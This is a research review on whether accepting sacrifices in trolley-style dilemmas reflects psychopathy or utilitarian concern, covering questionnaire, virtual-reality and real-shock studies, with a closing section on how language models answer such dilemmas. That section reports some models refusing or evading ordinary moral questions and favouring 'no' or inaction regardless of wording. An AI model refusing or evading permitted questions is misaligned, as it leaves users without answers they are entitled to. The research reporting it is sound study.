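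A utilitarian can agree with this criticism and take it further. In standard dilemmas, the utilitarian answer is always yes, so a person who approved of every killing would get a perfect score. Callous people look like good utilitarians only when the test leaves out the cases they get wrong, where the harm brings no net benefit. If the two kinds of case count equally, then in the process dissociation experiment with 198 people, high scorers on primary psychopathy gave the answer a utilitarian should give 56.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for low scorers. In the companion experiment with 184 people, the figures were about 60.5% and 62.5%.

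### Do people who accept sacrifices care more about everyone?

Utilitarianism tells people to promote everyone's wellbeing impartially. Someone who leans towards it should be more willing than others to help distant strangers, and less inclined to favour themselves. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, looked for this pattern in four samples of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Everyone judged personal dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and also answered other questions:

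- The first sample judged business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by about $3,000 a year.
- The second sample said how far they agreed with egoism and how close they felt to people all over the world. They also said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to charity.
- The third sample judged whether people in rich countries have duties to the world's poor and to future generations.
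- The fourth sample judged cases that set the greater good against one's own interests, family or country. They could also give away part of a real bonus of up to $1.

| Measure | People | Correlation with accepting sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency about business misconduct | 194 | 0.25 |
| Belief that only self-interested action is rational | 283 | 0.16 |
| Imaginary donation | 283 | −0.12 |
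| Identification with all humanity | 283 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Belief in duties to the poor and future generations | 190 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Impartial answers in "greater good" cases | 232 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Real donation | 232 | 0.10 (not significant) |

People who accepted more sacrifices did not score higher on any measure of impartial concern. Samples of this size could miss a correlation of 0.1 but would probably have detected one of 0.25, so a strong link between accepting sacrifices and impartial concern is unlikely.

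The evidence that people who accept sacrifices are selfish is weaker. In half of the second sample's dilemmas, the sacrifice also saved the decision-maker, and the links with egoism and low donations came mostly from these. Accepting such sacrifices correlated at 0.19 with the egoist belief and −0.18 with the imaginary donation. When only other people benefited, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.04, neither significant. So people who would push a stranger to save other strangers were not noticeably more egoistic or less generous than those who refused.

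In Bartels and Pizarro's data, psychopathy was linked most strongly to answers on the dilemmas that put the decision-maker in danger, which raises the question of whether self-interest explains part of the link. The second sample helps answer it. Primary psychopathy correlated at 0.41 with people's expectation that they would carry out the sacrifice when it saved them too, and at 0.28 when it saved only others. The correlations with thinking the sacrifice right differed in the same direction, but by less (0.24 against 0.16). When Kahane and colleagues compared people above and below the middle of the psychopathy scale, the extra effect of self-interest was significant only for what people expected to do.

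For the fourth sample, Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis lists a correlation of −0.33 between psychopathy and sacrificial choices, the outlier among their results. The minus sign appears to be a mistake. People in this sample rated how wrong the sacrifice was, so a negative correlation means that those with more psychopathic traits found it *less* wrong. If every sample counts equally, correcting the sign would raise the overall average from 0.16 to about 0.20. It would also raise the average for personal dilemmas from 0.06 to about 0.12, assuming the sample is among the 11 results in that category. The link between psychopathy and sacrificial choices is still weak, but the results vary less than they seemed to.

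### Accepting harm and helping impartially

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) went on to argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that utilitarianism combines two attitudes that most people do not hold together, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Instrumental harm is the attitude that harming some people is acceptable when it helps more people. Impartial beneficence means counting everyone's welfare equally, even when this requires real personal sacrifice.

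The public reaction to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer illustrates the difference. In 2017, disability activists angry at his support for the infanticide of some severely disabled babies stopped him from giving a video talk to a student club in Canada. The club belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others and that Singer's arguments for giving to charity had helped to inspire. The protesters objected to his views on instrumental harm, while the students admired his impartial beneficence.

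To measure the two attitudes, the researchers developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They collected 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, both utilitarians and their opponents, to review them. After revisions, 960 people rated their agreement with 77 statements, and the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer in similar ways. Four of the nine statements in the final scale concern instrumental harm, for example that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, for example that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one.

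The two attitudes were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people, who also answered other questions:

| Measure | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting sacrifices in personal dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Impartial answers in "greater good" cases | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.50 |
| Agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism | 0.16 | 0.37 |
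| Empathic concern | Lower | Higher |
| Identification with all humanity | Lower | Higher |
| Primary psychopathy | Higher | No significant link |

Psychopathy is linked to the part of utilitarianism that permits harm, while people who endorse the part that demands equal concern for everyone tend to be more sympathetic to others and more religious. Kahane and colleagues cite further support from studies of people who gave a kidney to a stranger. These donors had a larger right amygdala than other people and were better at recognising fear in faces, whereas psychopathy has been associated with a smaller amygdala and more difficulty recognising fear.

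One result in the table fits less well, because people high in impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to accept sacrifices. The four earlier studies had found no such link. The researchers suggest that the wording may explain the difference, since the newer dilemmas asked what someone else should do. Whatever the reason, impartial concern may contribute to some people's sacrificial choices.

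### Why philosophers hold both attitudes

Among 81 people working or studying in moral philosophy, the two attitudes correlated at 0.75, probably because philosophers often reason from explicit theories. Anyone who accepts that the right act is always the one with the best outcome for everyone, counted equally, has to accept both the duty to give and the permission to harm. Most people have no such principle. Kahane and colleagues suggest that in ordinary people the attitudes may even be in tension, because the unsentimental outlook that makes it easy to dismiss rules against harm may also make demanding ideals of altruism less appealing.

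The figure of 0.75 probably overstates the connection among philosophers in general. The researchers deliberately recruited through mailing lists of groups that leaned towards utilitarianism and groups that leaned against it. A sample with many people at both ends of a debate will show a strong correlation between any two views that divide the sides. In addition, more than half the participants were graduate students.

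It is also unclear whether training in philosophy brings the attitudes together. The correlation between them was about as high among the graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78). Students may learn the theory early, or people who already hold both attitudes may be more likely to take up moral philosophy.

### Conway and colleagues' reply

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, including Greene, disputed the conclusion that sacrificial choices have little to do with utilitarianism. Their 2018 paper, *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, reported seven studies. Philosophers who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices. In the studies of ordinary people, the researchers reproduced many of the earlier findings with standard dilemmas.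 They then used process dissociation and found that antisocial traits were associated with weaker rejection of harm, not with more concern for outcomes.

They conclude that ordinary people's sacrificial choices partly reflect a moral concern to minimise harm. They also found that standard dilemmas can hide a difference between people for whom being moral is central to their self-image and everyone else. The first group scores high on both concern for outcomes and rejection of harm. As Everett and Kahane (2020) point out in *Switching Tracks?*, these two tendencies cancel out in the standard dilemmas, so the group seems no different from others.

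The philosophers' answers show that the dilemmas can identify utilitarians in a group where some people hold the theory, but not that other people who accept the sacrifice hold it too. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of moral dilemmas, calls the inference from philosophers to other people a non sequitur, because it assumes that both groups have the same reasons for their answers.

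Much of the remaining dispute is about what "utilitarian" should mean. Conway and colleagues use it for any judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive, and distinguish five levels:

1. The judgement agrees with what utilitarianism recommends.
2. It comes from adding up costs and benefits.
3. It comes from real concern for the greater good in that situation.
4. It comes from a general concern for the greater good.
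5. It comes from applying utilitarian theory.

The man who enjoys pushing people reaches only the first level. Process dissociation suggests that some people reach the third, but the evidence does not show that they reach the fourth. According to Everett and Kahane, people who score high on concern for outcomes in the dilemmas are no more likely than others to think that the affluent should do more for the world's poor, and in some results they are less likely to. Conway and colleagues accept that their measure tracks concern for reducing harm in the case at hand, not a wider commitment to the good of all.

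Even the third level is hard to establish from patterns of answers. Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, stress that process dissociation scores describe how people respond and do not reveal their philosophical commitments or mental processes. A high score for concern about outcomes shows that the benefits affected someone's answers, but not that the person valued everyone's life equally. In sacrificial dilemmas, people are also more willing to save relatives than strangers, and compatriots than foreigners.

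People can care about how many lives are saved without being utilitarians. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, notes that most people think it better to save more lives than fewer, and that a rule may be broken when following it would do great harm. Few people agree with Kant that lying is wrong even to prevent a murder. But someone who would lie to save a life may still think it wrong to lie for a small overall gain, whereas a utilitarian would have to approve of that lie.

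### Does it matter who accepts a view?

A critic who argues from the psychopathy findings that utilitarianism is false needs two further premises. The first is that people who accept sacrifices are expressing support for utilitarianism, and the second is that the bad character of a theory's supporters is evidence against the theory.

The evidence counts against the first premise. People with more psychopathic traits do not care more about outcomes, and they are no more sympathetic to the impartial side of utilitarianism. An egoist, like a utilitarian, rejects moral rules that get in the way of his aims, but the two disagree about whose good matters. Kahane and colleagues compare this to inferring that someone is an atheist because he sees nothing wrong with eating pork, when he may be a Christian fundamentalist.

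The second premise would be false even if every psychopath were a convinced utilitarian, because a cruel person can be right about a moral question, even for bad reasons. Bartels and Pizarro themselves reject the inference, writing that "the characteristics of a theory's proponents cannot determine its normative status".

Character can still affect how much evidence someone's agreement provides. If a colour-blind man says that two pieces of cloth match, his opinion gives little reason to believe it, because he would have said the same if one were red and the other green. But it gives no reason to think the cloths differ. In the same way, if callous people accept the push because they do not feel the objection to it, their agreement adds little to the case for pushing without counting against it. This would weaken an argument that pushing must be right because many people approve of it, but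 not the arguments that utilitarians actually give, such as that every person's wellbeing matters equally.

The philosopher Tyler Paytas defended utilitarianism in a 2014 reply to Bartels and Pizarro, *Sometimes Psychopaths Get It Right*. He questioned whether their data supported their conclusions and argued against drawing any moral conclusions from the data. As the title suggests, a utilitarian can hold that a callous person may be right about the footbridge case and still be a bad person.

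Utilitarians can say this because they can judge acts and characters separately. An act is right if it has the best outcome, and a character trait is good if having it leads to better outcomes over a lifetime. Reluctance to kill is an excellent trait by that standard, since killing hardly ever saves five people. It may still lead a good person to the wrong answer in the rare case where killing would save them. Bartels and Pizarro acknowledge that an emotionally detached person might act for the greater good where others could not, but reply that such situations are too rare to serve as a measure of everyday moral judgement. A utilitarian can accept that reply, because it is an objection to using sacrificial dilemmas as a test, not to utilitarianism.

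### Greene's argument that refusals are unreliable

Greene's argument is about where moral judgements come from, not the character of the people who make them. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski (2022) distinguish a direct version of the argument from an indirect one.

The direct version starts from the fact that people judge the footbridge case differently from the switch case largely because the bystander on the footbridge has to use physical force. Greene argues that it makes no moral difference whether a death involves a push or a lever. He concludes that people's answers depend partly on something irrelevant and are to that extent unreliable.

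The cases also differ in that the man on the bridge dies as a means of saving the others, and a defender of the refusals might appeal to this. But it explains only part of the gap, because most people still accept the sacrifice in the loop case, where a man's body stops the trolley without anyone pushing him. To justify the rest, the defender would have to say that pushing someone matters morally in itself, which few philosophers believe.

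But the argument does not show which answer is mistaken. As Greene acknowledges, people may object too strongly to pushing the man or too weakly to killing the worker with the switch. Someone who decides that the cases should get the same answer could refuse in both. The conclusion also applies only to cases like these. Most people think they should keep promises and not shoplift, and the trolley cases do not show that these beliefs depend on anything irrelevant.

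The indirect version is meant to settle which answer to trust:

1. When a problem is unfamiliar, people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar, including climate change and global poverty.
3. Refusals to sacrifice someone come from automatic emotional reactions, and sacrificial choices come from conscious reasoning.
4. On unfamiliar problems, people should therefore trust the utilitarian answer more.

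Dale and Gawronski reject the third step, using results from the CNI model. If sacrificial choices come from reasoning about outcomes, then giving people a distracting task should make them less sensitive to consequences. In two experiments, such a task reduced acceptance of sacrifices by strengthening people's general preference for inaction, but their sensitivity to consequences did not change. In another two experiments, some people judged whether an act was acceptable and others said whether they would do it, on the assumption that the second question feels more personal and so provokes more emotion. The second question also strengthened the preference for inaction, but it made people less sensitive to moral norms, whereas Greene's theory would predict greater sensitivity.

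Greene could say that emotional refusal appears in the model as a preference for inaction. Dale and Gawronski reply that putting people in a happy mood, which is supposed to dampen negative feelings about causing harm, lowered their sensitivity to norms but did not change their preference for inaction. Each result might fit Greene's theory if emotion affected a different part of the model each time, but then the theory would explain little.

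This is a good case against a neat division between emotional refusals and reasoned sacrifices, but it doesn't rule out emotion having some part in refusals. The experiments on personal involvement changed the question rather than the amount of physical force, and Dale and Gawronski accept that the two questions may differ in other ways. Their conclusions also depend on the CNI model, whose assumptions are disputed. In other experiments, drugs that alter people's emotional state have changed their answers, and people with little empathic concern are more willing to push. A weaker version of the third step, that feelings make some people refuse, is quite plausible.

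The argument has another weakness that does not depend on the CNI model. Even if sacrificial choices do come from conscious reasoning, they are not necessarily more reliable. Dale and Gawronski point out that one process can be reliable without being more reliable than another. Reasoning also needs premises. Arithmetic shows that five is more than one, but not that lives may be added up and traded in this way, which is the point in dispute. Reasoning can also lead to selfish conclusions rather than utilitarian ones. Everett and Kahane cite research in which deliberation helped people override ordinary moral rules for their own benefit.

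The first two steps are also hard to apply to the footbridge case. A runaway trolley and a man heavy enough to stop it are unfamiliar, but killing someone by pushing him from a height is not, and people have long experience of what happens when others feel free to use violence for what they think is a good cause. Whether the problem counts as unfamiliar depends on which of these features matters, and Greene and his opponents will disagree about that.

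### Using psychopathy to defend the emotions

Critics of utilitarianism could reverse Greene's argument. People who feel little aversion to harming others accept more sacrifices and often treat others badly in real life. The aversion therefore seems to be a good moral guide, and if people feel it at the thought of pushing the man, they should not push him.

This argument fails at its last step. A feeling can be a good guide in general and wrong in a particular case. Fear of heights keeps people away from cliff edges, but it can also stop them from crossing a safe glass floor. In the footbridge story, by stipulation, the push will work and nothing else will, which is almost never true of real violence. Ordinary experience therefore gives little evidence about whether the aversion is right in this story. People with psychopathic traits may also behave badly because they are impulsive or manipulative,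 so their behaviour does not show what the aversion alone contributes.

Sympathy can also be partial. It seems to favour the person a story singles out, even when many others are in danger. A utilitarian can reasonably say that the five workers deserve as much sympathy as the man on the bridge, and that feeling it mostly for him gives a distorted view.

The psychopathy findings count more against the idea that weaker emotions give people a clear view of costs and benefits. If that were true, callous people should be unusually good at telling useful harm from pointless harm. They are no better at it than other people, and in some samples they are worse. People may see more deaths as worse partly because they care about others. If so, a good utilitarian would need some of the same feelings that make it hard to push one person to their death to save several.

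## Do answers to imagined dilemmas predict what people do?

Answers to imagined dilemmas only weakly predict what people do. Far more people push the man in a simulation than say they would, and when participants had to choose who would get a real electric shock, their earlier answers poorly predicted their choices. Three experiments compared psychopathic traits with people's choices. None found a reliable link, but all three could easily have missed one.

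### Pushing the man in virtual reality

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) rebuilt the footbridge case in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset that put them on the bridge. A voice told them they could save the five people by pushing the large person, but that it was their choice. They then had ten seconds to push with a joystick or do nothing.

The researchers tested 40 people from a psychology department's participant pool and then 60 members of the public. Half of each sample faced the virtual case, and the other half read the footbridge case and nine other dilemmas.

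| Sample | Readers who called the push acceptable | Readers who said they would push | People who pushed in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant pool | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Public | 10% | 10% | 63% |

Greene's theory predicts the opposite, because a vivid scene should strengthen the emotional reaction against pushing. Participants' heart rates rose by about five beats a minute during the virtual dilemma, after falling during a practice task, but those whose heart rates rose more were no less likely to push. The recordings also covered the moments after the decision, so the rise may partly reflect a reaction to seeing someone die.

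Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five victims makes it feel worse to do nothing. The set-up may also have encouraged people to push. The voice presented pushing as the way to save the five, and participants had just practised pushing an object when they heard a tone. To check whether the joystick itself mattered, the researchers had 40 other people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and found no difference. But moving a joystick takes none of the physical force that makes people reluctant in the footbridge case, and participants also knew that nobody would die.

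These studies cannot show whether a person's answer predicts what that person does, because different people read the case and acted it out. In a later experiment, *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, the same people did both tasks after drinking either alcohol or a placebo. According to a review, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, they were also more willing to push in the simulation than to approve of pushing on paper, whether or not they had drunk alcohol. Alcohol caused some of the inappropriate reactions to emotional faces that researchers have found in psychopathy, but it did not significantly change people's judgements or actions.

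Both of the 2016 studies measured psychopathic traits with the Levenson scale. Among the 20 people from the participant pool who faced the virtual case, a score one standard deviation higher on primary psychopathy was associated with about three times the odds of pushing (p = 0.06). With so few people, the true figure could be anything from no difference to nearly ten times the odds. Francis and colleagues found no significant link among the 30 members of the public.

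In the second study, the people who faced the virtual case had higher primary psychopathy scores than those who read it (37 against 31 on average). Random allocation would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 attempts. The gap is unlikely to explain why so many people pushed in the virtual case, because in the first study the two groups had identical average scores and the difference in pushing was just as large.

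### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted participants to believe that the victims of their choice were real. They used mice because human victims would have had to consent, and the trolley case is a dilemma partly because the person sacrificed is innocent and has not consented.

208 students in Ghent rated ten imagined dilemmas online and completed several personality questionnaires, including the Levenson scale for primary psychopathy. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description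 of the same situation and said what they would do.

In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, whereas 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two groups, so part of this gap may come from differences between the groups.

The students' earlier ratings did not significantly predict what they did in the laboratory. Each extra point of approval for sacrifice, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of pressing the real button by 35% (p = 0.41). In the group that only imagined the mice, it raised the odds of saying they would press it by 114% (p = 0.03). Bostyn and his co-authors concluded that imagined dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. However, students who approved more of sacrifice pressed the real button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable about the choice.

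The data do not support so strong a conclusion about behaviour. The 95% confidence interval for the real choice runs from a fall of about 34% in the odds to a rise of about 174%, a range that includes the effect found for the imagined mice. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference directly and found no significant evidence that people's ratings predicted the real choice less well than the imagined one. The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, and Plunkett and Greene (2019) found that the difference between the two ratings predicted the real choice, although only at marginal significance.

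The comparison also gave the imagined version an advantage, because the students who got it answered straight after the ten dilemmas, while the others made their real choice a week or more later.

It is also uncertain whether participants believed the set-up. Only 12 said they had been completely sure that no shock would follow, and excluding them did not change the results. Most participants felt very uncomfortable. On average, though, they estimated a 55% chance that the mice would not be shocked. They gave this estimate after the timer had run out without a shock, so hindsight may have raised it.

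Primary psychopathy correlated at 0.24 with approval of the imagined sacrifices, in line with earlier research, but it did not significantly predict who pressed the button. Empathic concern and empathy for animals did not significantly predict this either. The researchers infer that the real choices came from "a genuine concern for the greater good", because these traits did not predict them and because more people chose the sacrifice when the mice were real.

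That does not follow, because a weak link would have been hard to detect. Only about 31 students left the five mice to be shocked. Even if psychopathic traits were as strongly correlated with what students did as with their answers to the imagined dilemma, a study like this would miss the link about 40% of the time.

Being more willing to cause harm in a real situation than in an imagined one is not always a sign of concern for others. Bostyn and his co-authors cite a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the situation was real.

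*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes another experiment, in which Gold and colleagues showed participants photographs and short biographies of children in a Ugandan orphanage and let them decide whether five children or one would lose meals. More people intervened to spare the five than said they would in a trolley case. But losing meals is much less serious than being killed, so the result does not show that real consequences caused the difference.

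### Shocks to human volunteers

Bostyn's team later used human recipients and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), 438 people saw three volunteers who were working with the researchers. Two of the volunteers would get a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. A later version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, adds a second study and brings the total to 794 people.

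Participants' answers to a set of imagined dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices to some extent. The paper's abstract calls the prediction moderate, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

The first study also varied how directly people caused the harm. Some had to walk up to the third volunteer and press a button on the volunteer's shoulder, while others could redirect the shock from a distance. This made no significant difference, although physical contact matters a great deal in imagined cases. However, the volunteers had agreed to be shocked and the pain was minor, so even people who would never push a stranger to his death may have had no strong objection to pressing the button.

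After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. If a person's own choice predicts their next one so poorly, even in the same setting, we shouldn't expect any questionnaire to predict a single act very well.

The reasons people gave also make their choices hard to classify as "utilitarian" or "deontological". Some people reasoned as those labels assume, by counting the shocks or refusing to cause harm. Others said that the pair at least had each other, or that they themselves did not want to be responsible for deciding who suffered. A participant who spares the lone volunteer out of pity for their being alone fits neither label.

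Neither abstract reports a result for psychopathic traits, so the largest of these experiments leaves that question open.

### Lying about coin tosses

Two studies by Ng and colleagues, described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, tested whether answers to dilemmas predict dishonesty. American online workers (273 in one study and 270 in the other) answered the CNI dilemmas and tried to predict 70 coin tosses. They reported their own results, so they could lie about any of them. In the first study, the three people with the best scores would each win $50. In the second, each correct prediction earned 10 cents for a charity of the participant's choice.

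An honest person will get about 35 of the 70 predictions right, and will reach 44 or more only about once in 50 attempts. The researchers therefore could not tell whether a particular person with a score of 40 had lied, but they could test whether some kinds of people reported higher scores than others. Seventy tosses also give a more reliable measure than a single choice about mice. Participants really could lie for money, whereas the mouse experiment depended on a faked harm.

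People who were less sensitive to moral norms in the dilemmas lied more, both for themselves and for charity. The dilemmas are about killing and saving people, so this suggests that the answers reflect a more general attitude to moral rules. Sensitivity to consequences did not predict lying for charity, though the stakes were low. Lying at every opportunity would have raised the donation from about $3.50 to $7, and a person who cares about outcomes might reasonably value honesty more than the extra money.

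Ng and colleagues also measured psychopathic traits, but the review does not report whether these predicted lying. We can't infer that they did from the links between psychopathic traits and low sensitivity to norms, and between low sensitivity to norms and lying, because the correlations are too weak. If sensitivity to norms correlates at −0.45 with psychopathic traits and, say, −0.20 with lying, the correlation between the traits and lying could still be anything from about −0.8 to almost 1.

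Brain scans of prisoners also don't show whether answers to imagined dilemmas predict behavior. In *Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making* (2018), researchers gave 67 prisoners a chance to gain money dishonestly. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in handling conflicting impulses, was less active in the more psychopathic men when they made dishonest decisions. That may mean they felt less torn, but feeling less torn would not show that they lied more often than others.

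### How far the findings extend to conduct

The link between psychopathic traits and sacrifice has so far been established only for what people say. The virtual-reality studies and the mouse experiment give no good evidence that it extends to what people do, but they are too imprecise to rule this out. None of them tested offenders or people with clinical psychopathy.

It is still unclear whether callous people are more willing than others to harm one person when it would spare several. Psychopathy is still connected with harmful behaviour in general, though this is partly true by definition, because the PCL-R counts antisocial behaviour towards a person's score.

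Researchers could answer this question with an experiment as large as the one with human volunteers. If about 80% of people chose the sacrifice, around 620 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, the average that Marshall and colleagues found for imagined dilemmas. As with imagined dilemmas, the researchers would also need a version with one volunteer on each side, so that redirecting the shock would not reduce the number of people shocked.

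None of these experiments compared autistic with non-autistic participants or reported results for autistic traits, so they provide no comparable evidence about autistic people. Autistic people's answers to imagined dilemmas are a poor basis for guessing how they would act. In the virtual-reality studies, what some people said differed from what others did by more than 50 percentage points, over twice the 22-point difference that Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found between autistic and non-autistic adults in the footbridge case.

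## How do language models answer the same dilemmas?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer sacrificial dilemmas like people with psychopathic traits. Like most people, the models are more likely to endorse diverting the trolley than pushing the man. Unlike people, many models change their answer when the same choice is phrased differently. Developers replace models every few months, so these results may not hold for the successors of the models tested.

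### The switch and footbridge cases

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, tested whether models that reason before answering make more sacrificial choices. They put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, which answers immediately, and o1-mini, which reasons first. GPT-4o answered yes to diverting the trolley in 41.5% of attempts, and o1-mini did so in 99.2%. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini answered yes in 40.1% of attempts and refused to answer in another 33.1%.

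The prompt gave the name of each dilemma without a description, along with the question "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?" In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with four OpenAI models and several wordings. The table gives the percentage of yes answers. The last two models listed reason before answering.

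| Model | Switch, named only | Switch, described | Footbridge, named only | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o refused or evaded the question about diverting the trolley in 69% of its answers, so its 14% approval rate does not show that it objects to doing so. When the prompt described the case, all four models nearly always said yes. Reasoning made a difference only in the footbridge case, where the two reasoning models often accepted the push and the other two did not.

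Even this pattern depends on the wording. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing the man was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time. It also answered yes to a version of the switch question in which he had swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its answers may have had little to do with the case. GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, from 30% yes to the original switch question on 5 March to 14% nine days later, even though the model version and the question were the same.

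With the cases described, GPT-4o shows the usual human contrast, but more extremely, while o3 and o3-mini choose to push the man at rates fairly close to the 51% of people who would do so in the 42-country study. *A moral Turing test* reports that two much older models, both versions of GPT-3.5, were also more willing to accept harm in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones.

### Answering "no" and doing nothing

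*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people on a wider range of realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. They were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

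A second study, with 490 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether you would leave the call to help and when asked whether you would stay on the call instead. The human participants and GPT-4o did not show this bias.

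These models prefer inaction more strongly than most people do. People with psychopathic traits tend to have a slightly weaker preference for inaction than average, so the models differ from them even more.

The two biases are easy to confuse. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 218 pairs of questions in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its pain. The first question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will intervene to stop it. Someone who answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, so the answers reflect no consistent view about what should happen to the deer.

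The models answered no to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. The rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. Across eight of the models, the average was 30% for the selected dilemmas and about 12% for a sample of the rest.

In Lee and colleagues' questions, "no" always means doing nothing, so what they call a bias towards inaction could be merely a preference for the word "no". GPT-4o, the exception to the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' study, had the lowest rate of all 13 models.

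Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the influences on models' answers by varying the question, the order of the options and the labels for the answers. Huang tested ten models between June and August 2026 on 20 of the dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues had used. The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. With "yes" listed first, the model was 91 percentage points less likely to favour an option when favouring it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because fewer than half of the matched sets of answers were complete.

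GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias of this kind, but it seemed to tend to approve of whichever action was described in the question (an effect of 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1). When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### What training, reasoning and language change

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harmful answers. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the later training causes both biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes their test, which compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with only the first stage of training had neither. Centaur, which other researchers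 had made by training Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments, also had neither. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but other companies train their models differently.

Asking a model to reason first reduces the biases but doesn't remove them. In Lee and colleagues' study, asking the models to think step by step cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to give an answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double "no" answers to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has given a first answer, its later reasoning tends to justify that answer.

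Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive even to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models on dilemmas about self-driving cars in several languages and found that the same model's preferences varied with the language. A result from one English prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer in another language.

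### Sensitivity to rules and to outcomes

Psychopathic traits go with a weak response to norms, and sometimes to consequences. To see whether models share this pattern, researchers need a measure of a model's views that does not depend on yes-or-no answers. Huang asked each model to rate both options in every dilemma using many scales and wordings. A score of −1 means that only the option that respects a moral rule is acceptable, and +1 means that only the option that breaks it for the greater good is acceptable. The table shows the models' scores on four dilemmas when set to reason before answering, and the share of people who chose to break the rule in Cheung and colleagues' data.

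| Dilemma | People | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | 20% | −0.87 | −0.95 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| Rwanda | 40% | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.53 | +0.99 |
| Lifeboat | 33% | +0.01 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.41 |
| Rope ladder | 71% | +0.14 | +0.51 | +0.33 | +0.75 |

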